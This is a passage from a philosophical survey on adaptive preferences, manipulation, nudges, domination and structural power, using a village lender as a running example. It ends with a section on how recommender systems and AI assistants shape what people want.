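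Khader considers these moves ad hoc. Liberals usually object to coercion because they value autonomy, so a theorist who separates the two has to explain what else makes coercion wrong. She also asks Mackenzie why, if self-determination and self-governance are both parts of autonomy, a large gain in one shouldn't make up for a loss in the other. Mackenzie could say that self-governance matters more because it is the core of autonomy. But then, Khader suggests, it would be simpler to use "autonomy" only for self-governance and call the rest "opportunity".

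Jonathan Parry's work on paternalism in general may supply the missing explanation. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies and property. Others violate that right when they try to benefit a competent person against her will. A person doesn't need much power or many options to be competent, so the serf could have this right as fully as his lord. If Parry is correct, people with less autonomy in Oshana's sense have no less protection.

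Khader's practical worry would remain, because officials who hear that a woman is not autonomous may still conclude that she can't think for herself. They are less likely to do so if a theorist says exactly what she lacks. For example, a theorist could criticize the law for barring her from owning land or leaving her husband, rather than say that her choices are not her own, which is easily taken as a criticism of her. Mackenzie's dimensions allow this precision. *How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy* defends accounts like Mackenzie's against Khader, provided that theorists make them less abstract and less Western. It argues that theorists should consider how aspects of identity such as race, class and gender combine, and it applies the revised account to commercial surrogacy.

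A woman may disagree with outsiders who judge whether she is autonomous. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (2022) draws on Westlund to argue that a dialogical account is better placed than others to deal with such disagreements. This would mean asking the woman for her reasons and taking her answers seriously, as the physician in Benson's case failed to do with his wife. The method works less well if she cannot speak freely. A woman whose husband controls the money and sits in on the interview may give the answers he wants, and Oshana's theory explains this better than Westlund's.

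## Are preferences adapted to bad circumstances autonomous?

A wife may tell an interviewer that she is content, even with her husband out of the room, because she has come to want the life she has. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster explored how this can happen, using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. In his account, the fox unconsciously turns against the grapes to escape the discomfort of wanting something he can't have.

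Elster described a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If somebody kept the fox in the fable away from the grapes, these utilitarians would see no loss, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

### What adaptation is not

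People often want less of something after learning more about it. If the fox finds a fallen grape and it tastes sour, he has a good reason to lose interest. He might also learn that reaching the grapes would take an exhausting climb, and give up while still believing they are sweet.

People can also change their wants on purpose, which Elster called character planning. A runner with a ruined knee may decide to learn to like swimming by going to the pool every morning. Elster noticed that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, whereas people who adapt unconsciously tend to lower their opinion of what they can't have, often by more than they need to.

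A person can accept a lesser option without changing what they want. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds that she lacks the talent for composing and takes up philosophy. Her ranking stays the same, so her preferences haven't adapted. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

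Many supposed examples of adaptation may be second-best choices. In *On Liberty*, Mill described polygamous marriage among the Mormons as voluntary for the women. Enoch points out that a woman who agrees to become a man's third wife may prefer this to staying unmarried in her community. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers it to a marriage between equals, which nobody has offered her.

### From the fox to Vasanti

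The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but someone who has been poor or subordinate since birth may never have wanted anything better. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore studied how people get used to such conditions over a lifetime, rather than how they suddenly stop wanting something. Nussbaum wrote about poor working women in India who stayed with husbands who beat them. One, Vasanti, thought it was bad that her husband hurt her, but she saw such treatment as an ordinary part of life for a wife who depends on a man.

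It is unclear what Vasanti preferred. Unlike the fox, who came to think the grapes were sour, she did not come to think the beatings were good. She may have stayed because she had nowhere better to go, which would make staying a second-best choice. Or she may have come to expect nothing better from a marriage. That is closer to what Nussbaum meant by habituation, though it may have changed Vasanti's beliefs about what a wife can expect more than it changed what she wanted.

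The philosopher Ann Cudd wrote about "deformed desires", where oppressed people want what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such desires may come from absorbing an oppressive ideology. Benson's college student, who spends a lot of time and money on her looks, is an example. She learned a standard that makes her unhappy and now wants to meet it, but she didn't give up on anything because it was out of reach. Philosophers use "adaptive preference" for her case, Vasanti's and the fox's, though a theory that explains one may not explain the others.

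### Autonomy, welfare and interference

When philosophers call a preference adaptive, they may mean that it isn't autonomous, that satisfying it won't make the person better off, or that others may override it. These are separate claims. Suppose Enoch's teenager unconsciously stops wanting a career in music because she can't have one, and comes to prefer philosophy. On Elster's view, her new preference is not autonomous. But satisfying it may give her a much better life than continuing to long for a music career, and nobody would be entitled to force her back into music.

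Enoch's main example is harder. A woman grows up in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and prefers it that way. Satisfying this preference damages her health, whether or not the preference is autonomous. Even if it is not, forcing her to eat could humiliate her and turn her family against her.

Enoch thinks adapting preferences to bad circumstances is usually irrational in one respect, because it responds to the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers a man money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money makes the belief worth having but is no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the fox will feel better if he stops wanting the grapes, but this doesn't make them sour. Enoch denies that this irrationality makes a preference any less the person's own, and he adds that adapting can help oppressed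 people survive.

### Hidden explanations

Elster believed that adaptation undermines autonomy but never gave a positive definition of it. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Colburn defined autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. He argued that a person isn't deciding for herself when her preference has a covert explanation, one that would no longer explain the preference if she knew about it.

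Colburn illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. Someone who finds out about the frames may reject the desire or decide that she has her own reasons to want ice cream. Either way, the hidden frames don't fully explain what she now sincerely wants. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

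This improves on Elster's own description, because most preferences form unconsciously and many are harmless. People get hungry without deciding to, and they stay hungry when they learn why. The runner also still loves swimming when she knows how she came to love it.

Colburn's account fits the fox better than it fits lifelong habituation. A woman might say, "I put up with this because my mother taught me to", and go on putting up with it. The explanation isn't hidden from her, so her preference passes Colburn's test. He offers the test only as a necessary condition for independence, so he could add others, but he would then need something other than covert influence to explain what is wrong in her case.

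### Endorsing an adapted preference

Marilyn Friedman thinks that a woman who stays with an abusive partner can be autonomous if she has reflected critically on her options and endorsed staying. She might have considered a shelter and her sister's spare room, and decided that leaving would be worse for her children. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the test is the person's own appraisal of them. His argument is about rationality rather than autonomy, but both philosophers deny that a preference is discredited just because the person adapted it to their options.

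Enoch replies with a version of the hungry woman who fully endorses her hunger. She wants to eat less than her sons, wants to be a woman who wants this, and has no rebellious desire. Enoch thinks this harmony shows how deep the oppression goes. He considers the answer that if no part of her objects, she has no self left for the oppression to thwart, but rejects it as too depressing to accept without a struggle.

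A depressing conclusion can still be true, but Friedman could give a better answer. She requires critical reflection for autonomy, and a woman who has never imagined a family that shares its food equally may not have reflected much on her preference. If she has stayed with such a family, thought about it and still prefers her own way, it is harder to say that the preference isn't hers. Whether her preference is autonomous therefore depends heavily on what she has had the chance to compare.

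### Flourishing instead of autonomy

Serene Khader thinks the main problem with these preferences is their effect on people's lives. Her 2011 book focuses on what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences. Roughly, these are preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. Khader thinks a person can hold such preferences and still be fully autonomous.

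Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes Khader's approach as "deliberative perfectionist". It is perfectionist because it relies on a view about what is good for people, and deliberative because officials and the women concerned are supposed to work out together what to do. A health worker could start from the hungry woman's malnutrition and ask her how she could eat more without losing her place in the family. The health worker wouldn't have to decide whether the woman's preferences are autonomous.

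This also discourages outsiders from blaming a woman's psychology for problems that her circumstances explain. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, quotes researchers who say that girls in Vietnam have trouble completing school partly because they cannot "imagine expressing their own opinions". She says such claims have become common in stories about women in the global South. Lessons in expressing herself will not keep a girl in school if her family can't pay the fee.

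Khader's approach works best where people broadly agree about what is good, as they do about having enough to eat. It is less helpful for the case of Benson's student, who is healthy and successful. It may also leave out differences in autonomy. Two women might be equally malnourished for different reasons. One learned to want less because her family punished her whenever she ate her fill. The other gives up food out of love, in a place where nobody expects wives to do so. Khader can treat them differently, because she also considers the conditions in which a preference formed. But the women seem to differ in whether they are acting on their own preferences, which is a matter of autonomy, as well as in how their lives are going.

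### Enoch on injustice

"False consciousness" is an old Marxist term for the mistaken outlook that leads people to accept their own oppression. Enoch, a liberal, thinks liberals need the idea too. In his view, a preference is less autonomous if an injustice against the person helped to shape it in the appropriate way. The hungry woman's preference fails this test because a social order that violates her rights produced it. The teenager's preference for philosophy passes because her lack of talent is not an injustice against her, though it would fail if someone had lied to her about her talent.

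How much autonomy is lost depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played in shaping the preference. A person can also make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and endorsing it anyway. And an injustice can cause a preference without making it less autonomous. Someone whose kidnapper locks him in a room with a piano may come to love playing, and Enoch thinks this love can be fully autonomous. He admits he can't say exactly which causal connections undermine autonomy and relies on intuitions about cases.

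Usually, one reason not to interfere with someone's choices is that they express her own commitments. Enoch concludes that this reason weakens, and may disappear, if injustice gave her those commitments. He calls this conclusion dangerous, and adds that it does not itself give anyone a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail, and officials can seldom tell an adapted preference from a sensible choice among bad options, where the reason not to interfere still applies in full. The hungry woman also still has what Enoch calls sovereignty, the final say over her own life, and overriding her would violate it.

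Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample. A gay man in a homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone. He can't stop attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to value working with them for its own sake. Oppression caused this preference, but the preference seems to be his own. Enoch could reply that the man has made it his own, or that the causal connection is like the one in the piano case. But until Enoch says more about which causal connections undermine autonomy, he could reply this way to almost any counterexample.

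Pettigrew also worries that the account is circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Everyone learns to want the role they are offered, and gets it. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adapted in a way that undermines autonomy, but Enoch can't tell whether they are without first knowing whether the society is unjust. The objection is serious for this society but matters less for the hungry woman, because we can see that her family divides food unfairly without first deciding whether her preference is autonomous.

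Pettigrew has since proposed looking at how the pressure works. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because society and a partner punish refusal. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to what parents do, and Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective. He contrasts Holt with someone who became self-denying because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Her preference protects her from punishment, and the threat left her little room to decide whether to adopt it.

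This explains the activist well, since he too learned to value something by doing it. But a girl whose family keeps her at home also pays close attention to housework, and may find real value in it. She has good grounds for thinking housework is worthwhile, but much weaker grounds for ranking it above school, which she hardly knows. Pettigrew can allow for this, because he also says people need access to other ways of thinking.

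### Everyone adapts

Everybody has limited options, and most people come to like some of what they can get. If none of these preferences were autonomous, and others were allowed to override preferences that aren't autonomous, hardly anyone's choices would be safe from interference.

Friedman avoids this problem because people can endorse their adapted preferences, and Khader avoids it because most adaptation does no harm to basic flourishing. Colburn has more trouble, because people presumably often stop wanting jobs or partners they can't have without realising that they have talked themselves out of it, and he has to say that the resulting preferences are not autonomous. He can accept this if he denies that a lack of autonomy justifies interference, and the teenager's case suggests he should deny it.

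For Enoch, the answer depends on how much injustice there is. On a demanding theory of justice, many people's preferences will be less than fully autonomous. He considers this a worry about politics, and perhaps about the human condition, rather than about his theory. That is a fair response about autonomy. But he also thinks that such preferences have less protection from interference, so in a very unjust society, the people with the most to fear from officials would lose some of that protection.

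### When people say they are satisfied

Governments and charities often ask people how satisfied they are, and the answers can be misleading even if nobody's preferences have adapted. Enoch cites research on patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Patients with a permanent colostomy felt better than they had expected to, and better than patients with a temporary one, but they would still have preferred to live without it.

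Suppose a ministry can afford one new secondary school. In a village that has never had one, girls rate their education at 8 out of 10. In another village, where the school has just closed, they rate it at 4. If the ministry follows the scores, it will build in the second village, and the girls in the first will go without a school because they never expected one.

The theories imply different ways of checking the scores. Under Colburn's, the ministry would ask whether the girls would still be satisfied if they understood why they are, which is hard to find out with a questionnaire. Under Friedman's, it would give more weight to the girls' answers after they had visited a school and thought about it. Under Khader's, it would look at whether the girls can read and what work they can get, and then plan the school with them.

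Under Enoch's theory, we should ask whether anyone wronged the girls by leaving them without a school. If someone did, the girls' satisfaction does not excuse that wrong. Enoch also points out that people consent to one option over a specific alternative. A girl who says she would rather stay at home than walk two hours to a bad school has not agreed to go without a better school nearby.

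## When is it wrong to influence what someone wants?

A girl's wants can adapt to life without a school even if nobody tried to change them. Lenders, advertisers, officials and parents often do try to change what people want, and much of this influence is harmless. Philosophers have tried to work out which kinds of influence wrong the person influenced.

### Six ways to sell a loan

Suppose a woman in the village is deciding whether to borrow 1,000 to buy a sewing machine, and the lender wants her to say yes.

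He could use rational persuasion, which means giving her reasons she can check for herself. For example, he could show her what a neighbour earns with the same machine and what the loan would cost.

He could offer an incentive, such as cutting the monthly interest rate from 3 per cent to 2. She then has a new reason to borrow, but may still decide that the machine isn't worth it.

A nudge would not change her options or their prices. For example, his form could list the loan of 1,000 at the top and a loan of 400, enough for a second-hand machine, further down.

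Someone could manipulate a mother by talking about her sister's children and their new uniforms until she is ashamed of what her own children wear. Manipulation is usually taken to be neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but its exact definition is disputed.

Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. For example, a lender who also owns a woman's house can threaten to evict her unless she borrows from him. The threat works because she can reason clearly about what would happen if she refused.

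Now suppose the lender owns her house and could evict her whenever he liked, but has never mentioned it. She borrows because she thinks it unwise to disappoint him, though he may not have tried to influence her. This is domination, which means being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it.

Incentives and threats change a person's options, while persuasion and manipulation change how she sees them. Manipulation can also affect more than one decision. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If the lender keeps shaming the woman, she may come to care about keeping up with her sister long after she has repaid him.

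### Getting round a person's reasoning

Manipulation can bypass a person's reasoning, but it doesn't have to. If a message that flashed by too quickly to notice could make the woman want a sewing machine, that would be a clear case of bypassing reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips and nagging, and points out that none of them bypasses reasoning completely. Moti Gorin imagines a politician who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will think he is like them. The plan works only if the voters draw the inference he wants, so it depends on their reasoning.

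A looser version counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons as manipulation. This is too broad. A photograph of diseased lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, and a smart jacket at an interview is poor evidence of what someone is usually like, but few people would call either manipulative.

Massimo Renzo argues instead that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and does so through her own ability to deliberate. This fits the woman whom the lender shames, because she thinks hard about uniforms when she should be thinking about the interest on the loan. The theory still needs an account of which reasons count, since what is best for her, what morality requires and what seems reasonable to her may all differ.

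### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something less important to the decision. The woman would pay about 59 a month for two years at 3 per cent monthly interest, or about 1,417 in all. If the lender keeps talking about the 59 so that she never thinks about the 1,417, he has tricked her without saying anything false.

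Supporters of this account disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle originally used the manipulator's own standards, so a lender who sincerely believed that mothers ought to be ashamed of old uniforms would not be manipulating a mother by playing on her shame. Jason Hanna uses objective standards, which solves this problem, but an honest adviser who gets the facts wrong may then look like a manipulator. To avoid counting her as one, Hanna's view needs a condition about the adviser's state of mind.

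Nagging is hard for either version to explain. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't make his parents believe anything false. In his more recent theory, Noggle argues that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which he also counts as a mistake. Some parents do give in against their better judgment, but others may sensibly decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

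### Pressure

Other philosophers describe some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, though it would be awkward.

This account explains nagging and emotional blackmail but not misdirection, which may put no pressure on anyone. It also needs a way to exclude ordinary incentives, since a cheaper loan is also harder to turn down. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* says that there is a large grey area between persuasion and coercion, and that not everything in it is manipulation. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when someone aims it at a supposed weakness in the other person. The patient's wish to please his doctor might be such a weakness.

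Rudinow's full definition of manipulation covers both deception and playing on a weakness. It fits more cases than either idea alone, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition could explain this. In his view, cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, and people call an influence manipulative when it seems like operating the person as one would a machine.

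### Must manipulation be hidden?

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They hold that manipulation in general is hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Once she knows what somebody is trying to do, she can take it into account like any other fact, and the decision is hers.

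In one thought experiment, a woman who ought not to drink has two groups of friends. One group openly parades martinis in front of her. The other secretly arranges for her to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she decides to stay sober. The example is meant to show that only the second group manipulates her, even though it leads her to the better decision.

Klenk (2021) collects counterexamples in *(Online) manipulation*. In one from Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. His tactic is obvious, and because he thinks her guilt is appropriate, he isn't tricking her by his own standards either. In an example from Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and doesn't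 hide his purpose. She relapses after a stressful event, and he gets the promotion.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that an open influence someone can't resist is coercion, and that someone who can resist it but doesn't has acted on bad reasons. This doesn't fit the alcoholic. Nobody threatened her, and staying sober was an acceptable option, so this isn't coercion in the usual sense. Saying she acted on bad reasons leaves out her colleague, who chose the drink because he knew her weakness.

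Klenk adds that if manipulation has to stay hidden, the same act stops being manipulation when the target happens to see through it. This objection is weaker, because a defender of the hidden-influence view can say that the lender tried to manipulate and failed, just as a liar whom nobody believes has still tried to deceive.

The counterexamples show that manipulation can be open. Secrecy still makes it worse, because the woman can't resist or later complain about a tactic she doesn't know about.

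### What makes it wrong

Influencing what someone wants can be wrong even when it leaves them better off. A lender might shame a woman into taking a loan that doubles her income, and she could still object to how he persuaded her.

Many philosophers say that manipulation undermines autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's condition of procedural independence, for instance, means that a want is not autonomous if the person came to endorse it through manipulation. Sarah Buss objected in 2005 that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that courtship often involves manipulation people would not want to do without. But a woman who borrows money because of a false deadline serves her own ends less well than if she had chosen with accurate information, even though the choice is hers. Buss's point about courtship is better, and it suggests that some manipulation wrongs nobody.

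Other philosophers object to how the manipulator treats his target. Claudia Mills wrote that he uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason works as well for him as a good one. This helps explain why people resent manipulation that benefits them. Suppose a friend exaggerates a woman's fears to stop her going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but an honest way would have been better. On this view, manipulation usually counts against an act, but something more important can outweigh it.

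Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, such as the right not to be deceived. Her view explains why the false deadline is wrong, but it is harder to say which right the lender violates when he says only true things about the uniforms.

### Are nudges manipulative?

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly by arguing that some choice architecture is unavoidable. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. Even if she gives both figures, she has to give one first.

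The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that people have less control over how they reach their decisions when a government steers them by means other than rational persuasion, even if it leaves all their options open. Nudges have modest effects on average, but the objection doesn't depend on how often they work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded train to answer the argument that influence is acceptable because it is unavoidable. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but it is still wrong for a man to use the crush to push a rival job candidate out of the door and make him late for his interview.

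The comparison is good but not exact, because the man on the train could have not pushed, whereas a lender has to put some loan first. He knows that people tend to pick the first loan on a form, so even if he chose the order at random, he would know that the first one would get extra customers. He therefore does nothing wrong just by choosing an order that affects what people pick, but he can choose it for better or worse reasons. He could list the loans by total cost, or ask the woman how much the machine costs before he shows her any. Putting the most profitable loan first because tired people pick it is much harder to defend to her.

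Whether a nudge is wrong also depends on how it works. Employees may stay in a pension plan because they take the default as advice. If the firm believes the advice, it has given them a reason of sorts; if not, it has tricked them. Employees who stay in only because they never get round to filling in the opt-out form have been given no reason at all, and theirs is the case that should worry Hausman and Welch.

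Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. They approve of nutrition labels, whose purpose anyone can see. They are less sure about a letter from Minnesota's government telling people that 90 per cent of residents pay their taxes, because its purpose may have been hidden. The research on disclosure described earlier found that telling people about a nudge did not change its effect, so officials may lose little by disclosing one. But if disclosure doesn't help people resist a nudge, it may protect their control over their decisions less than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suppose.

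### Influence without a plan

Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne thinks she is manipulating them.

Klenk says a person acts manipulatively if he uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons she may have for doing so. Suppose the lender sends 1,000 households a letter that sets out the costs, and another 1,000 a letter with a photograph of a smiling family. The first letter brings him 20 customers and the second brings 30. He then sends everyone the second letter and never asks why it works. He has no wish to deceive or shame anybody, but on Klenk's definition he is acting manipulatively.

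Klenk first called this carelessness but prefers "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggests laziness. Many manipulators plan thoroughly but don't care whether their targets see any reasons.

If the letter about costs had brought in more customers, the lender would have sent that one to everyone, with equal indifference. Oddly, the definition would still count him as acting manipulatively, although the woman would have learned what she needed to know. Klenk can accept this because the definition covers only manipulative action, not what it takes for someone to be manipulated. It also applies to many parents of small children and many designers of nudges, and Klenk suspects that such parents often act permissibly. The definition therefore identifies a fault in how the lender chooses his methods, but showing that he wronged the woman requires a further argument.

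A computer program could run the same trial and pick the photograph without anyone looking at the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. Some might say it is, because manipulation requires no intention, or that the program can't manipulate anyone, because it has no intentions. Others say it manipulates in a looser sense. The fault might also lie with designers who took too little care to prevent it. This last answer is the most useful in practice, because the designers could have acted differently.

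### Power that nobody has to use

Even an indifferent lender is trying to get people to borrow, but a landlord who never mentions eviction may not be trying to influence his tenant at all, so theories of manipulation don't help much in judging him. Philip Pettit's account of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) does apply to him. Pettit argued that people are unfree when someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A tenant of a kind landlord still depends on his staying kind, so she has reason to keep him happy. To be free of that dependence, she needs a tenancy law and a court that will enforce it.

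Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer replied that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the landlord is certain never to evict her, they see no loss of freedom. Pettit's view seems stronger in the case of the loan, because the landlord's power affected the woman's decision even though he did nothing. But it did so only because she knew about it. If she had not known that he owned her house, it would be harder to say what she had lost because of his power.

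In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of exercising power. Moneylenders, for example, might defeat a proposed cap on interest rates in an open vote. They might be so influential that nobody dares to propose one. Or they might shape people's wants and beliefs so that nobody thinks of a cap, because 3 per cent a month seems like the normal price of a loan. Lukes thought the third way could be the most effective, since it prevents people from having a grievance.

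Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and whose prosperity depended on the company, did not act until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up, without the company having to do much.

A theory like this can be hard to test because contented people and people silenced by power may behave the same way. Crenson's comparison helps because it suggests what the people of Gary might have done without such a powerful employer. Without such evidence, Lukes has to rely on a claim about people's real interests, and an outsider who makes that claim risks the mistakes that Narayan and Khader warned about.

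### A pattern with no manipulator

Suppose ten lenders each advertise loans for weddings. Every advertisement is accurate, and no family depends on any one lender. After some years, families feel ashamed to hold a wedding without borrowing. No lender intended this or could have caused it alone.

Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, distinguish two kinds of criticism of companies that use artificial intelligence to analyse people's data and then try to change their behaviour. One concerns whether each interaction wrongs the individual, while the other, structural criticism, concerns the arrangement as a whole, including how it distributes power, knowledge and wealth. They accept that online advertising sometimes manipulates people, but argue that the structural criticism has more force because the effect of advertising on any one person is usually small.

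Suppose a letter raises each household's chance of borrowing by one percentage point. Hardly any household could show that the letter caused it to borrow. But if the lender sends the letter to 100,000 households, about 1,000 more of them will take out loans, and the lender can choose the districts where this happens. Benn and Lazar conclude that the real problem is legitimacy, because companies have acquired this sort of power without any process that entitles them to it.

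This helps with cases where no individual has done anything wrong, but it has a drawback. If a lender tricks a woman, she has a complaint of her own, whatever her neighbours think. But nobody has a right to a particular pattern of borrowing across the country, so people have to decide together which pattern they want. They may disagree, since some may like the big weddings and be happy to pay for them.

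### Questions for the lender

The accounts would put different questions to the lender, and only some of the answers depend on what he intends.

| Account | Question | Do his intentions matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo on reasoning | Are you making it harder for her to respond to her reasons? | Yes, he must interfere on purpose |
| Noggle's early account of trickery | Do you think the beliefs and feelings you are encouraging are correct? | Yes |
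| Pressure | What will it cost her to refuse you? | Usually, since most versions require deliberate pressure |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Could she easily find out how you are influencing her? | Yes, he must mean to hide it |
| Hausman and Welch on nudges | Why are you steering her when you could give her reasons? | Yes |
| Klenk | Did you care whether your method would show her any reasons to borrow? | Partly, since he must want her to borrow but need not want to mislead her |
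| Pettit | Who could stop you if you decided to misuse your power over her? | No |
| Lukes | Does your power explain why nobody here complains about interest rates? | No |
| Benn and Lazar | What entitles you to influence so many people? | No |

If the lender hands the work to a program that has no intentions, the questions about intentions apply to the people who built it or chose to use it. They may truthfully say they never meant to mislead anyone, but whoever controls the program would still have to answer the last three questions.

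## What changes when AI systems become part of the surroundings?

The lender's program sends letters and counts the replies, but people use other programs for much of the day. A recommender system selects the posts, videos or products that each user of an app sees, and a chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Both usually rely on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that people wrote. A girl deciding whether to leave school may now consult a video feed and a chatbot as well as her teacher and her aunt. Teachers and aunts influenced children long before these systems existed, so it isn't obvious what the systems add.

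### From nudges to hypernudges

In *'Hypernudge'*, an early answer to this question, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) compared a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. Drivers can ignore either, but a speed hump treats every vehicle alike, so it also slows ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to an individual driver and, if she misses a turning, works out another from her new position and the traffic ahead.

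Yeung called guidance of this kind a "hypernudge". Unlike an ordinary nudge, it keeps changing, because what a person does affects what she sees next. The company behind the system can also use her data for other purposes and adjust her options when it notices a trend among its other users. Search engines work in a similar way. A search may return hundreds of thousands of results, but most people look only at the first page or two, so whoever ranks the results has a good deal of influence over what people read.

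Some hypernudges may be as extraordinarily powerful as Yeung thought, but their ability to adapt doesn't prove it. Ordinary nudges have small effects on average, and one that adapts to a person could still have a small effect on her. Google Maps is also a reassuring example, because the driver has chosen where to go and the software affects only how she gets there. Someone who opens a video app usually hasn't decided what to watch, so the app has more influence over what she ends up wanting to watch.

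### Schools, advertising and custom

AI systems can adapt to each user while reaching millions of people. Either ability alone differs from older influences only in degree, but the combination is newer. A good teacher also adapts to each pupil, and the girl's aunt knows things about her that no app records, but an aunt can influence only a few nieces. National curricula and television advertisements also reach millions of people, but every pupil with the same textbook gets the same lesson. Facebook, as Yeung points out, can affect millions of users at once with a single change, and each of them may see something different.

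Influences also differ in how quickly they can change. Customs can take generations to change, China took six years to introduce its new textbooks, and an advertiser can replace a failed campaign within weeks. A feed can change between one video and the next, which gives outsiders less time to examine it. Economists could measure the textbooks' effect because whole year groups had used the same books for years.

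Conversation is a bigger change, because textbooks and posters can't ask or answer questions. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) points out that an AI assistant can ask its user follow-up questions in natural language. Her answers can reveal which reasons matter to her, and the assistant can use those reasons in its next reply. Teachers and aunts have always been able to do this, but Schiller and colleagues also argue that a human assistant has a position and surroundings of her own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. The girl can discount her aunt's advice because she knows how her aunt has lived. She has less to go on with a chatbot, though she could ask how the company that runs it makes its money.

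Schiller and colleagues also discuss a definition by Gabriel and co-authors, under which an AI assistant acts as its user expects and avoids surprising her. This protects people from software that does things they never asked for. But if a girl has learned to expect little from school, an assistant that fits her expectations may help keep them low. Gabriel and co-authors would let the assistant suggest something new if it asked permission first, which would reduce the problem.

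Custom can be at least as hard to examine as software because, according to Bourdieu, people forget that they learned their habits. Schools and advertising are easier to examine, since parents can read a textbook and anyone can look at a poster. But the girl's mother and teacher don't see her feed, and even the engineers who built it may be unable to explain why it showed her a particular video.

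Nobody controls a custom. Governments usually control schools, and voters can sometimes replace governments. Hayek's reply to Galbraith relied on competition between companies. It is weaker if a few companies select most of what people see, although those companies also compete and their users can put down their phones. Yeung stresses that companies such as Google and Facebook have far more power than any one user, and she doubts that asking each user for consent is an adequate remedy. In one case she discusses, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them, to test whether the emotions in other people's posts affected their own. After protests, the company admitted that it had mishandled the study, but it continued to supervise itself through a new internal review.

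### Earlier alarms

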